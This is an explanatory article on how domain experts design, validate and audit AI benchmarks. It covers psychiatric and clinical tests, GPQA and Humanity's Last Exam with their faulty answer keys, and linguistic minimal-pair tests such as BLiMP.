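# Domain experts in the design and validation of AI evaluations, and the risk of expert bias

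## What do domain experts do in an AI evaluation, and who counts as one?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most current evaluations test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text and respond to written instructions called prompts. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which have a fixed set of questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers so that anyone can compare models.

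Software engineers can write and mark a test of school arithmetic without help. For a test of psychiatry, syntax or organic chemistry, they generally turn to domain experts, who have recognised training or experience in the field and are distinct from the developers of the AI system. Nobody can look up the right answer to many questions in these fields, so the experts' judgement becomes the standard, and any mistakes or shared prejudices they have affect the scores.

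### One evaluation from start to finish

MENTAT tests language models on everyday psychiatric work. Nine practising US psychiatrists built its 203 questions without any help from a language model (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025, *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*).

The team first had to choose MENTAT's construct, meaning the ability or quality they wanted it to measure. Most medical tests of AI reuse examination questions, although exam scores only weakly predict how well doctors perform in practice. Lamparth and colleagues instead chose sound decision-making in ordinary psychiatric care, and covered five kinds of decision: diagnosis, treatment, monitoring, documentation and triage (judging how urgent a case is).

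Five of the psychiatrists then wrote the test's questions, or items. Each item describes a case and offers five possible answers, one of which the writer marked as correct. A colleague checked every item, and the two settled any disagreements by debate. The result was the answer key, the answers that the makers count as correct. The key gives a single right answer for each of the 146 items on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring. The other 57, on triage and documentation, deliberately leave room for disagreement because reasonable psychiatrists differ over whether to admit someone involuntarily or how to bill for a visit. Eight of the experts rated the options for these items from 0 to 100, and a statistical model turned 657 sets of ratings into probabilities that an expert would prefer one option to another.

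A single item can also serve as a probe, a small test of one ability or piece of knowledge. MENTAT replaces the patient's age, ethnicity and gender with slots wherever they have no bearing on the decision. Anyone can then run the same case with a male, a female and a non-binary patient and check whether the model's answer changes.

Unlike multiple-choice items, open-ended answers need graders, who usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or scale levels. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) uses 23 criteria to score answers to 47 questions on women's health. The weights of these criteria reflect an opinion about clinical danger. An answer gains six points on one criterion if it is free of unsafe advice and loses five if it isn't, while a formatting failure loses only one point.

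Experts may also grade the answers. Under the protocol in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025), two general practitioners score each answer independently. If their scores for an item differ by more than 10 points, a more senior colleague arbitrates or all three confer until they agree, a step testers call adjudication.

Larger projects divide the work further. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split 14 clinicians among four roles. Two defined the scope, seven wrote the scoring criteria, three checked each criterion against the medical literature, and two ruled on disputes.

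Interpreting the scores also takes knowledge of the field. All ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested answered at least 311 of 319 questions about clinical guidelines correctly, yet none earned half the available points on cases built from real laboratory reports. Zhao and colleagues caution that difficulty alone may not explain this gap, because the two parts of the test also differ in answer format, rubric and the information supplied. The results therefore may not show that models know the rules but cannot apply them.

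Few projects keep their experts involved throughout. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. Eighteen teaching experts contributed to more than 130 practice dialogues, and some revised the scoring criteria in workshops. The experts found grading too tedious because they had to read whole conversations and justify every rating. The developers, confident that they had learned how the experts would judge, took over the grading and shared it with an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. A team can therefore truthfully report using expert criteria even when most of its scores come from people or programs without that expertise.

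### What a score measures

Psychiatrists would probably readily accept MENTAT's construct, but other constructs are harder to define. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the example of measuring how much text a model produces that demeans social groups. Researchers start with a broad idea that people understand in many ways. They narrow it to an explicit definition, such as the presence of certain language patterns, like comparing a group to animals or a disease. Next they build instruments: guidelines for annotators, a procedure for training them, and a rule for adding up the counts. They then apply the instruments and check the resulting measurements. Wallach and colleagues want the definition kept separate from the instruments so that people outside machine learning, including members of the groups concerned, can dispute it before technical detail obscures it.

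The concepts that benchmarks measure are often disputed. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were for concepts with many competing definitions or no clear one. An expert who defines such a concept for a benchmark takes a side in a dispute within the field.

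Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The US professional standards for educational and psychological testing tie it to a proposed use, and Shepard (2016) stresses that this definition treats interpretation and use as one idea. The same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. MENTAT may be valid for comparing models on US psychiatric decisions. Lamparth and colleagues say it should not be applied to other health systems, and a good score would not by itself justify letting a model treat patients anywhere.

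Reliability is how far scores stay the same when the grader, the occasion or the sample of items changes. It does not guarantee validity. A computer that compares a model's choice with a wrong answer key will return the same wrong mark every time. Nor is disagreement between raters always a defect: Lamparth and colleagues kept the items on which their psychiatrists agreed least, because discarding them might have removed the very ambiguity that they wanted to capture. (Researchers have several statistics for agreement, each with its own assumptions.)

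### Random error and bias

Suppose an answer deserves 70 points out of 100, and each grader's score is off by about 10 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaging the scores of more graders reduces this random error. If the graders err independently, the average will typically be off by 10 divided by the square root of the number of graders, which is 5 points with four graders and 2 points with 25.

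Now suppose that every grader also dislikes the style of the answer and takes off 6 points for it. The average of 25 graders will be near 64, and the average of a thousand will be even nearer. Each grader's score is T + b + e, where T is the deserved score, b is the shared bias and e is the grader's own random error. Averaging shrinks the typical size of the random error from σ for one grader to σ/√n for n graders, but it leaves b unchanged. A bigger panel can even mislead, because the margin of error narrows around the wrong score.

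Expert bias is a systematic skew in a result caused by who the experts are or how they judge. The more widely a panel shares a bias, the less averaging its scores will reduce it. For example, a severe grader tends to score the same answers lower than other graders do. This lowers every score when the grader works alone, but averaging removes much of the effect on a large panel with a normal mix of strict and lenient graders.

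MENTAT handles severity differently, using only the order in which a rater placed the options. A strict psychiatrist who gives two options 40 and 10 therefore counts the same as a lenient one who gives them 90 and 60. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that experts prefer option i to option j is 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)), where each β is the strength of an option as judged by the experts. The full version adds two terms for each rater to account for individual habits, such as how sharply someone separates good options from bad. Lamparth and colleagues did not treat all such differences as noise, since some psychiatrists may hold stricter professional standards. But a preference shared by the whole panel would become part of the β values, and no adjustment for individual raters could detect it.

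Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a likely source of this kind of bias in their benchmark. Its laboratory records come from patients in China, its evidence is mostly Chinese guidelines, and the testing and scoring were done in Chinese. A model that relied on equivalent international guidance may have lost points for it. Adding fifty more physicians from the same hospitals would make the scores steadier but wouldn't correct this bias.

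*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by a particular question, such as one with confusing wording, from errors caused by circumstances, such as a participant being tired. Adding graders does not fix a confusing question. Evaluators need to rewrite it or use enough different questions that one bad one matters little.

### Competence and performance

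Even an accurate score records only what a system did on one test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it shows on a particular occasion, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate it with one student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. For machines, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids claiming that a machine "knows" things as people do. They argue that AI researchers apply the distinction unevenly, readily doubting that a good score shows real ability but seldom doubting that a bad score shows the lack of it.

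Tests of grammar show why evaluators should doubt a model's failures as well as its successes. An experimenter can ask a model which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which comparing probabilities often gave better results. The explicit question also requires the model to state a judgement about grammar, and a model may fail to do that even though it tracks the grammar correctly.

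Researchers disagree about where to find a language model's competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) locates it in the model's probabilities and treats prompted answers as performance. *XCOMPS* (2025) places probabilities between performance and competence, and locates competence only in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. This second view seems too strong, since a researcher may find information in the activations that the model never uses to produce an answer.

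Experts can blur the distinction between performance and competence without noticing. In the laboratory cases of Zhao and colleagues, the models averaged 0.366 out of 1 for applying medical evidence to the patient and only 0.165 for matching the case to evidence. To earn the matching points, a response had to state the relevant rule and name a source, most often a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice, but they accept that the low score partly measures whether models cite sources without being asked. The score therefore doesn't by itself show that the models don't know the evidence.

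### Who counts as an expert

Many researchers do not say what makes someone an expert, even though the answer key often depends on the experts' authority. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, searched the titles in dblp, a bibliography of more than six million computer science publications, for phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert". They narrowed 712 results to 112 publications that described the development of a machine-learning system. For each, they recorded how it defined expertise, and at what stage and in what role experts or non-experts took part. Both researchers coded a tenth of the papers and divided the rest between them.

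In 51 of the 112 papers, Díaz and Smith found no explicit criteria for the experts or non-experts involved. They then tried to infer a definition from the research design, but found no obvious one for 29 papers. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The most common bases for expertise they could identify were profession (31 papers), education and certification (30), and work experience (20), with some papers counted more than once. Experts mostly supplied data or explained established facts. Only four papers involved them in deciding what the system should predict and how people should use it.

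The review covers machine learning in general, including many systems older than today's language models, and its title search misses papers that mention experts only in the text. Its proportions are therefore weak evidence about current benchmarks. Still, papers with expertise in the title should have been the most likely to define it.

Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to check, but the training they certify may not fit the question. For example, the panel that wrote reference answers for Maurya and colleagues included gynaecologists, fertility nurses, and orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training. The surgeons were well suited to the benchmark's one question on bone health, but less obviously to its ten on fertility. Díaz and Smith borrow the term "epistemic trespassing" for the general problem of people competent in one field passing judgement in another.

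Practical experience supplies knowledge that textbooks leave out. Díaz and Smith describe a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which clinicians were told to set the guidelines aside and judge simulated cases from experience. Such knowledge is hard to put in writing. Szymanski and colleagues, for example, interviewed teaching experts whose short typed replies did not convey the reasoning behind their advice.

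The reviewed papers rarely sought lived experience, the knowledge people have from belonging to a community or undergoing something themselves. One exception compared how community members and graduate students of social work annotated Twitter posts that might predict offline violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, even though the students had formal training and community members had prepared them for the task. Díaz and Smith note that nobody knows how much the difference would have changed the resulting model.

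None of these grounds is best for every test, because the relevant knowledge depends on what the test is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues suggest that sociolinguists may be better at identifying patterns in demeaning language, while members of the targeted groups have experience of its effects. MENTAT's panel was diverse in ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, but all nine members were doctors. An all-doctor panel suits questions about drug doses. But people who have been involuntarily admitted might rate the options in questions about involuntary admission differently, and the panel had no members chosen for that experience.

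## How do subject specialists write and check test questions?

One psychiatrist wrote each MENTAT question and a colleague checked it. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the best-known tests of scientific knowledge, used longer procedures and more people. Both rely on questions with a single correct answer, which makes marking easy to automate. GPQA's specialists had to answer one another's questions without seeing the answer key. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam could instead approve a question after reading the writer's solution, and did not have to confirm that a long solution was right.

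### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. "Google-proof" means that a clever person from outside the field should fail to answer the questions even with a search engine.

A specialist writes a question with four options, marks the correct one and explains why. Another specialist in the same field answers the question, then reads the explanation and suggests changes. The writer revises the question, and a third specialist answers the new version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields try to answer it with unrestricted access to the web.

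Specialists chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results. People from outside the field chose it 34% of the time, even though they could search for more than half an hour. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

The outsiders' failure suggests that the answer is hard to look up. If specialists who did not write the question reach the same answer on their own, that suggests the key is right. If everybody fails a question, it may be extremely hard or its key may be wrong. An outsider's failure also doesn't show that a question requires reasoning, since the outsider may just lack a fact. The essay *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* objects on similar grounds to the common description of GPQA as a reasoning test.

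Many of the specialists' misses were their own mistakes on difficult material. Discounting the clear mistakes raises their agreement with the answer key to 74%. In the remaining quarter or so, a specialist disagreed with the key and nobody identified a clear mistake. Some of those questions were probably too hard for the specialist and others probably had wrong keys, but the percentages don't show how many there were of each.

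Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both specialists chose the keyed answer and at least two of the three outsiders answered wrongly. Rein and colleagues made an exception where one specialist answered wrongly but recognised the mistake after reading the explanation. Because of this exception, specialists score below 100% on Diamond; LabIndex, another site that collects results, gives their score as 81.3%. Even that figure overstates their accuracy, because their own answers helped decide which questions entered the subset.

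The best models reached 93–94% on Diamond by June 2026. LabIndex also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. If so, a model that scored 94.1% matched the answer key on 186 questions, including at least four invalid ones. Lucky guesses or training on the published questions could explain this. Either way, gaining another point or two on Diamond would be poor evidence that a model is better at science. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped Diamond from its main index as saturated, meaning that top scores were too close to the maximum to separate the models.

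### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first described it in *Humanity's Last Exam*. A later version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* under the names of the two organisations and a consortium of contributors. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the 2,500 public questions, of which 41% are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, and 7% in chemistry.

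Writers had to submit each question with its answer, a detailed solution, the subject, and their name and affiliation. The question had to be original, precise and hard to look up, and specialists had to be able to accept the answer as unambiguous. The organisers barred open-ended questions and questions of interpretation. These rules would have excluded MENTAT's questions on involuntary admission, where reasonable psychiatrists differ.

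The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. These rewards helped attract qualified people, but a writer could earn them only with a question that the leading models failed.

Each question went to several models before any human reviewer saw it. If the answer was a number or a short phrase, every model had to get it wrong. The rule for multiple-choice questions was looser because a model can guess the right option. Phan and colleagues write that one model could answer correctly, but in the *Nature* version the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding options.

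Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Human reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates. The organisers then chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set, which they use to check whether models have merely learned the public questions.

The reviewers had graduate degrees and picked submissions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the writer make it clearer and less open to dispute. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the questions with good ratings. The instructions called for precise questions with one objectively correct answer, but reviewers did not have to verify a writer's whole solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Many graduate-level solutions take longer than that to check, so approval often meant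 that a question looked sound to someone in the field.

The organisers kept correcting the test after its release. They invited the public to report faulty questions and paid for useful reports. They also used search-enabled models to find questions whose answers were easy to look up. They removed those questions and replaced some from a reserve pool, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site.

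### Why the hardest questions contain more errors

A model can fail a question because the question is hard, or because the answer key is wrong and the model's correct answer is marked as an error. A filter that keeps the questions models fail therefore keeps both hard questions and questions with wrong answer keys.

Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have wrong keys, and models' answers match 80% of the right keys and 2% of the wrong ones. The filter removes the questions where the answers match, which leaves 190 of the 950 sound questions and 49 of the 50 faulty ones. Wrong keys now make up 20.5% of the remaining 239 questions, about four times the original share, because the filter removed most of the sound questions but only one faulty one.

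In general, let w be the share of submitted keys that are wrong, r the rate at which models match right keys and m the rate at which they match wrong ones. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is then

w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − r)].

Stronger models make the problem worse. If they answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 of those would remain alongside the 49 faulty ones, so about half the test would be faulty. A 5% error rate that might hardly matter in an ordinary exam could ruin one built from the few questions that excellent models miss.

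These rates are invented for illustration. For a rough comparison, HLE's own figures show that about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (19%) passed the filter. If nearly every question with a wrong answer key passed, the filter raised their share about fivefold. The true factor may be lower, because a writer could try several versions of one question and each version may count as an attempt.

Human review can remove some of these errors. If reviewers caught half of the 49 wrong keys and rejected no sound questions, the error rate in the example would fall from 20.5% to about 11%. GPQA's procedure is stricter. Suppose two specialists answer each surviving question independently, and each picks the keyed answer 65% of the time when the key is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Keeping only the questions on which both match the key would leave about 80 sound questions and an average of 0.5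 faulty ones. It would also discard more than half of the sound questions, probably including many of the hardest. Real specialists share misconceptions and can misread a badly worded question in the same way, so actual error rates will be higher than this calculation suggests.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, attributed many of HLE's faults to its incentives. It argued that the demand for questions that models fail had produced "gotcha" questions so contrived that they confused their own writers and reviewers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which only five atoms have ever existed. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas, and published tables of the noble gases on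 Earth leave it out.

The example fits the explanation but does not show how much harm the prizes did. The organisers awarded them for the best questions, so a writer who wanted the money also had to impress people who cared about quality. The filter would also raise the proportion of honest mistakes even without prizes. An auditor could measure the effect of the money by comparing the error rate among the 550 prize-winning questions with the rate among the rest.

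### What the audits found

FutureHouse noticed problems when it tried its own agents on HLE's chemistry and biology questions. In 2025 it checked the answers and solutions against published research, using both human specialists and its own AI tools, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the text-only answers in those subjects (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points).

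One question was about how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment, and the answer in the key was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert both read the US pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring the contents of an ampoule to be used immediately. Another question listed nectar as a recorded food of adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects. FutureHouse found studies of aphids and occasional pollen in the diet of related insects, but nothing on snakeflies and nectar. This case is weaker because a record may still exist, but the failed search suggests that the question lacked the unambiguous answer the organisers had asked for.

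The 29% figure applies to only part of HLE. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the public questions, so even if the rate held for all of them, these faults would affect about 5% of the test.

HLE's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own checks in a revised version of their paper. They reported expert disagreement rates of 15.4% across the whole test and about 18% for a sample from biology, chemistry and health. When one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the figure for that sample rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. They also noted that physicians often disagree over complex health topics and that other expert-level tests show similar rates. The point about medicine is fair, but it is only a partial defence of HLE, because a test that promises one undisputed answer has a faulty question whenever competent specialists dispute the answer, regardless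 of who is right.

The number of objections required to flag a question greatly affects the results. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly object to 4% of sound answers. Requiring only one objection would flag about 12% of the sound questions, while requiring two would flag fewer than 0.5%. But requiring two would also pass every wrong answer that only one reviewer knew enough to catch.

The largest audit comes from Alibaba and its Qwen team, which develops language models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 public questions and judged the problem, the answer and the written solution separately. Outside specialists reviewed each question first. Several models then each attempted it eight times, so that the team could look closely at questions where the models' answers conflicted strongly with the answer key. Internal experts made the final decision and passed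 668 questions without changes.

Two independent teams of specialists proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable. Models supplied further suggestions and checks. Internal experts then chose or combined the repairs, keeping each question's original purpose. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts could not agree, the question depended on unstated assumptions, or the team lacked the necessary knowledge.

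Not all of the other 1,832 questions had wrong answer keys. Many revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed notation or ambiguous wording. Some questions stayed in the uncertain group because the auditors limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and generally left alone subjects with less settled standards. Among the questions that failed the first check, about 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine were invalid, while most of those in engineering and the humanities were uncertain.

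Judging by the published scores, roughly a quarter of the text-only questions seem to have needed a change that could affect the marking, although some of those changes were small. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions with a revised problem or answer, and 10.0 points on the full text-only test. If those questions account for the whole gain, they must make up about 26% of the test, because 0.26 × 38 is about 10. The same calculation gives almost the same share for most of the other models.

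The audits differ in which questions they covered and what they counted as a fault. FutureHouse counted contradictions with published research in two sciences, while HLE's makers counted disagreement among reviewers. Zhai and colleagues looked for any defect in three parts of each question and passed only questions they had no serious doubt about. The auditors also had different stakes in the outcome. FutureHouse builds research agents, HLE's makers were checking their own test, and Alibaba's models were among those scored.

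Auditors also rely on judgement when they correct a question. One computer science question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to say how often the larger model would accept the draft if both models were identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips can introduce tiny numerical differences between the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, because the acceptance probability is min(1, P_target / P_draft) and the two probabilities are equal. That is right in theory, but an engineer describing a real machine might still defend the original answer, so the question needed to specify whether it was about the algorithm or the hardware.

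### Scores and rankings

Wrong keys usually lower the scores of good models. If w is the share of wrong keys, a is a model's accuracy on sound questions and m is the rate at which it matches wrong keys, its score is

(1 − w)a + wm.

If every model matches wrong answer keys at the same rate, the errors lower scores and narrow the gaps between models but don't change their order. If the rates differ, the order can change. Suppose 20% of keys are wrong. Model A answers 50% of the correctly keyed questions correctly and model B answers 48%, but A matches 2% of the wrong keys and B matches 12%. A then scores 40.4% and B scores 40.8%, so the weaker model ranks higher. A model might match more wrong keys because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers or because it has learned the published answers.

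Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and listed detailed scores for seven of them. They report a typical gain of 7 to 10 points, although the gains for those seven models range from 7.8 to 11.5.

| Model | Original HLE (%) | HLE-Verified (%) | Questions with a revised problem or answer: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 |
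| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 |

The revisions broke a tie but otherwise left the overall order unchanged, so the errors made no difference to a buyer who wanted to know only which of these models did best. But the errors distorted the gaps between models. DeepSeek V3.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 15.5 points on the original test and by 11.8 after the revisions. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine. Errors can therefore matter more for close comparisons, or for comparisons within one subject.

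The repaired questions were also easier than the revised test as a whole. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, against 29% of the whole test. The difficulty filter would produce this result, since it would normally remove a question that models could solve unless something was wrong with the question. Another possible explanation is that the new keys are biased towards the answers that models tend to give, because models helped to suggest and check the repairs. A panel of specialists could test this by answering a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old or new key.

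Wrong answer keys also distort measures of calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. HLE has models state their confidence in each answer and compares this with how often they are right. A model that is 90% confident in a correct answer looks badly overconfident if the key is wrong. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, so some of its apparent overconfidence came from errors in the test.

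HLE has lost much of its original difficulty. The 2024 models first tested on it scored below 10%, and GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis's set of 2,158 text-only questions, at 55.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The higher figure is not directly comparable, but it is close to the maximum that wrong answer keys might allow. A model that solved every sound question and matched none of the wrong keys would score 75% if a quarter of the keys were wrong, or 85% if 15% were wrong. The gap between a current score and 100% is therefore a poor measure of what models still cannot do.

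HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes it in the current index and lists the original HLE and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, puts HLE-Diamond's weight in the index at 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in the firm's October 2026 tests. Because the questions differ, that score alone doesn't show how much of the model's lead over earlier HLE scores comes from a better model and how much from a better test.

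## How do linguists test language models, and can their intuitions be trusted?

FutureHouse could check answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. Linguists have no such record of which English sentences are acceptable, because speakers can always produce new sentences. Their answer key has to come from native speakers' intuitions, and often the native speaker is the linguist who wrote the sentence.

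Linguists call a sentence acceptable if it sounds right to speakers, and grammatical if it follows the unconscious rules of their language. They usually infer the rules from what speakers accept, but a sentence can be grammatical without being acceptable, or acceptable without being grammatical. "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" confuses most readers, but linguists have argued since the 1960s over whether it breaks a rule or only overloads memory.

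### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Both example sentences begin with "The cats", so those words contribute equally. Suppose a model then gives "annoy" a probability of 0.001 and "annoys" 0.0001, and gives "Tim" 0.002 after "annoy" and 0.003 after "annoys". Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.000002 for the rest of the acceptable sentence and 0.0000003 for the rest of the unacceptable one. The acceptable sentence is almost seven times as probable, so the model passes. Its score on a test is the percentage of pairs it passes, and guessing would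 score 50%.

The two sentences have the same length and nearly the same words, so neither has much advantage from being shorter or using more common words. The model also doesn't have to understand a question, so researchers can test systems that can't follow instructions.

### How linguists built BLiMP

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the best-known collection of minimal pairs, contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Each set tests one contrast in English. Linguists wrote a template for each set that fixed the order of the phrases. A program then filled the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, which the team had labelled with features such as whether a noun is plural or what kind of object a verb takes. A mistake in one template can therefore spoil all 1,000 pairs in its set, far more than the single question spoiled by a psychiatrist's mistake in MENTAT.

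Twenty lay people in the US who described themselves as native speakers checked the results by choosing the better sentence in each of five pairs from every set, for a total of 6,700 judgements. A set stayed in BLiMP only if most of them agreed with the linguists on at least four of its five pairs, and two further sets failed. The majority agreed with the linguists on 96.4% of the sampled pairs, while individuals agreed 88.6% of the time.

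The check covered only 335 pairs, or 0.5% of the test. A sample that size is enough to expose a template that fails regularly, but not one that fails only with certain words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues concede that the program occasionally generated odd sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that the comparison is still fair because both sentences in such a pair are equally odd. This argument answers the complaint about plausibility better than the one about variety.

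The pairs on subject-verb agreement have a different weakness. Linguists care about agreement because the verb agrees with the subject's main noun, wherever that noun stands, so a speaker has to track structure as well as word order. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, found that the subject is right next to the verb in two-thirds of BLiMP's agreement sentences. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun. A model could therefore score 100% by always making the verb agree with the leftmost noun, without tracking structure. That model would fail on a pair such as "The girls' brother sings" and "The girls' brother sing", because the leftmost noun is plural and the subject is singular.

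GPT-2, the best of the four models that Warstadt and colleagues tested, scored 81.5% overall, 7 points below the average individual and 15 below the majority vote. It did better than individual people on reflexives such as "Many girls insulted themselves" (99.6% against 97.5%), but much worse on islands, the parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move (70.6% against 84.9%).

### The dispute over 80 sentences

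Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) chose 80 sentences covering eight grammatical phenomena. Half of the sentences were grammatical. They asked three OpenAI models, including the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Each model judged every sentence ten times. Eighty native speakers did the same task, with ten people assigned to each phenomenon.

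The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time. None beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Text-davinci-003 answered "yes" most often, to 89% of the questions, and was right on 56%, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and more than 80% of the ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers more than people did when they saw an ungrammatical sentence again. Dentella and colleagues concluded that such models were not yet fit to serve as theories of human language.

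Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, turned the 80 sentences into minimal pairs by writing a partner for each that differed only in the relevant feature. The models assigned the correct sentence the higher probability at or near the maximum rate for seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, the stacked clauses in the sentence about the rat, on which people had also scored below chance, at 47.1%. The less probable a sentence was under a model, relative to its partner, the less often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two of the models.

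Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but participants accepted sentences of this kind 43% of the time. Some pronoun items counted "themselves" as an error when it referred to one person, which many speakers now accept. One group of participants agreed with the key on these items, and another accepted every sentence. For centre embedding, the key counted a sentence as grammatical however hard it was to understand, so its labels matched grammatical theory rather than many speakers' judgements. But disputed labels in a few phenomena can't explain why a model accepts most of the ungrammatical sentences in all eight.

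The question format explains more. People had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the instructions that people had seen, the "yes" bias disappeared in three of them. The two older models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human participants when scored against the original answer key.

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that this comparison held models and people to different standards, because people had judged single sentences while the models only had to rank pairs. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one model and 58% for another. The same researchers later added that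 the newer models might have been exposed to the 80 sentences online before Hu and colleagues tested them.

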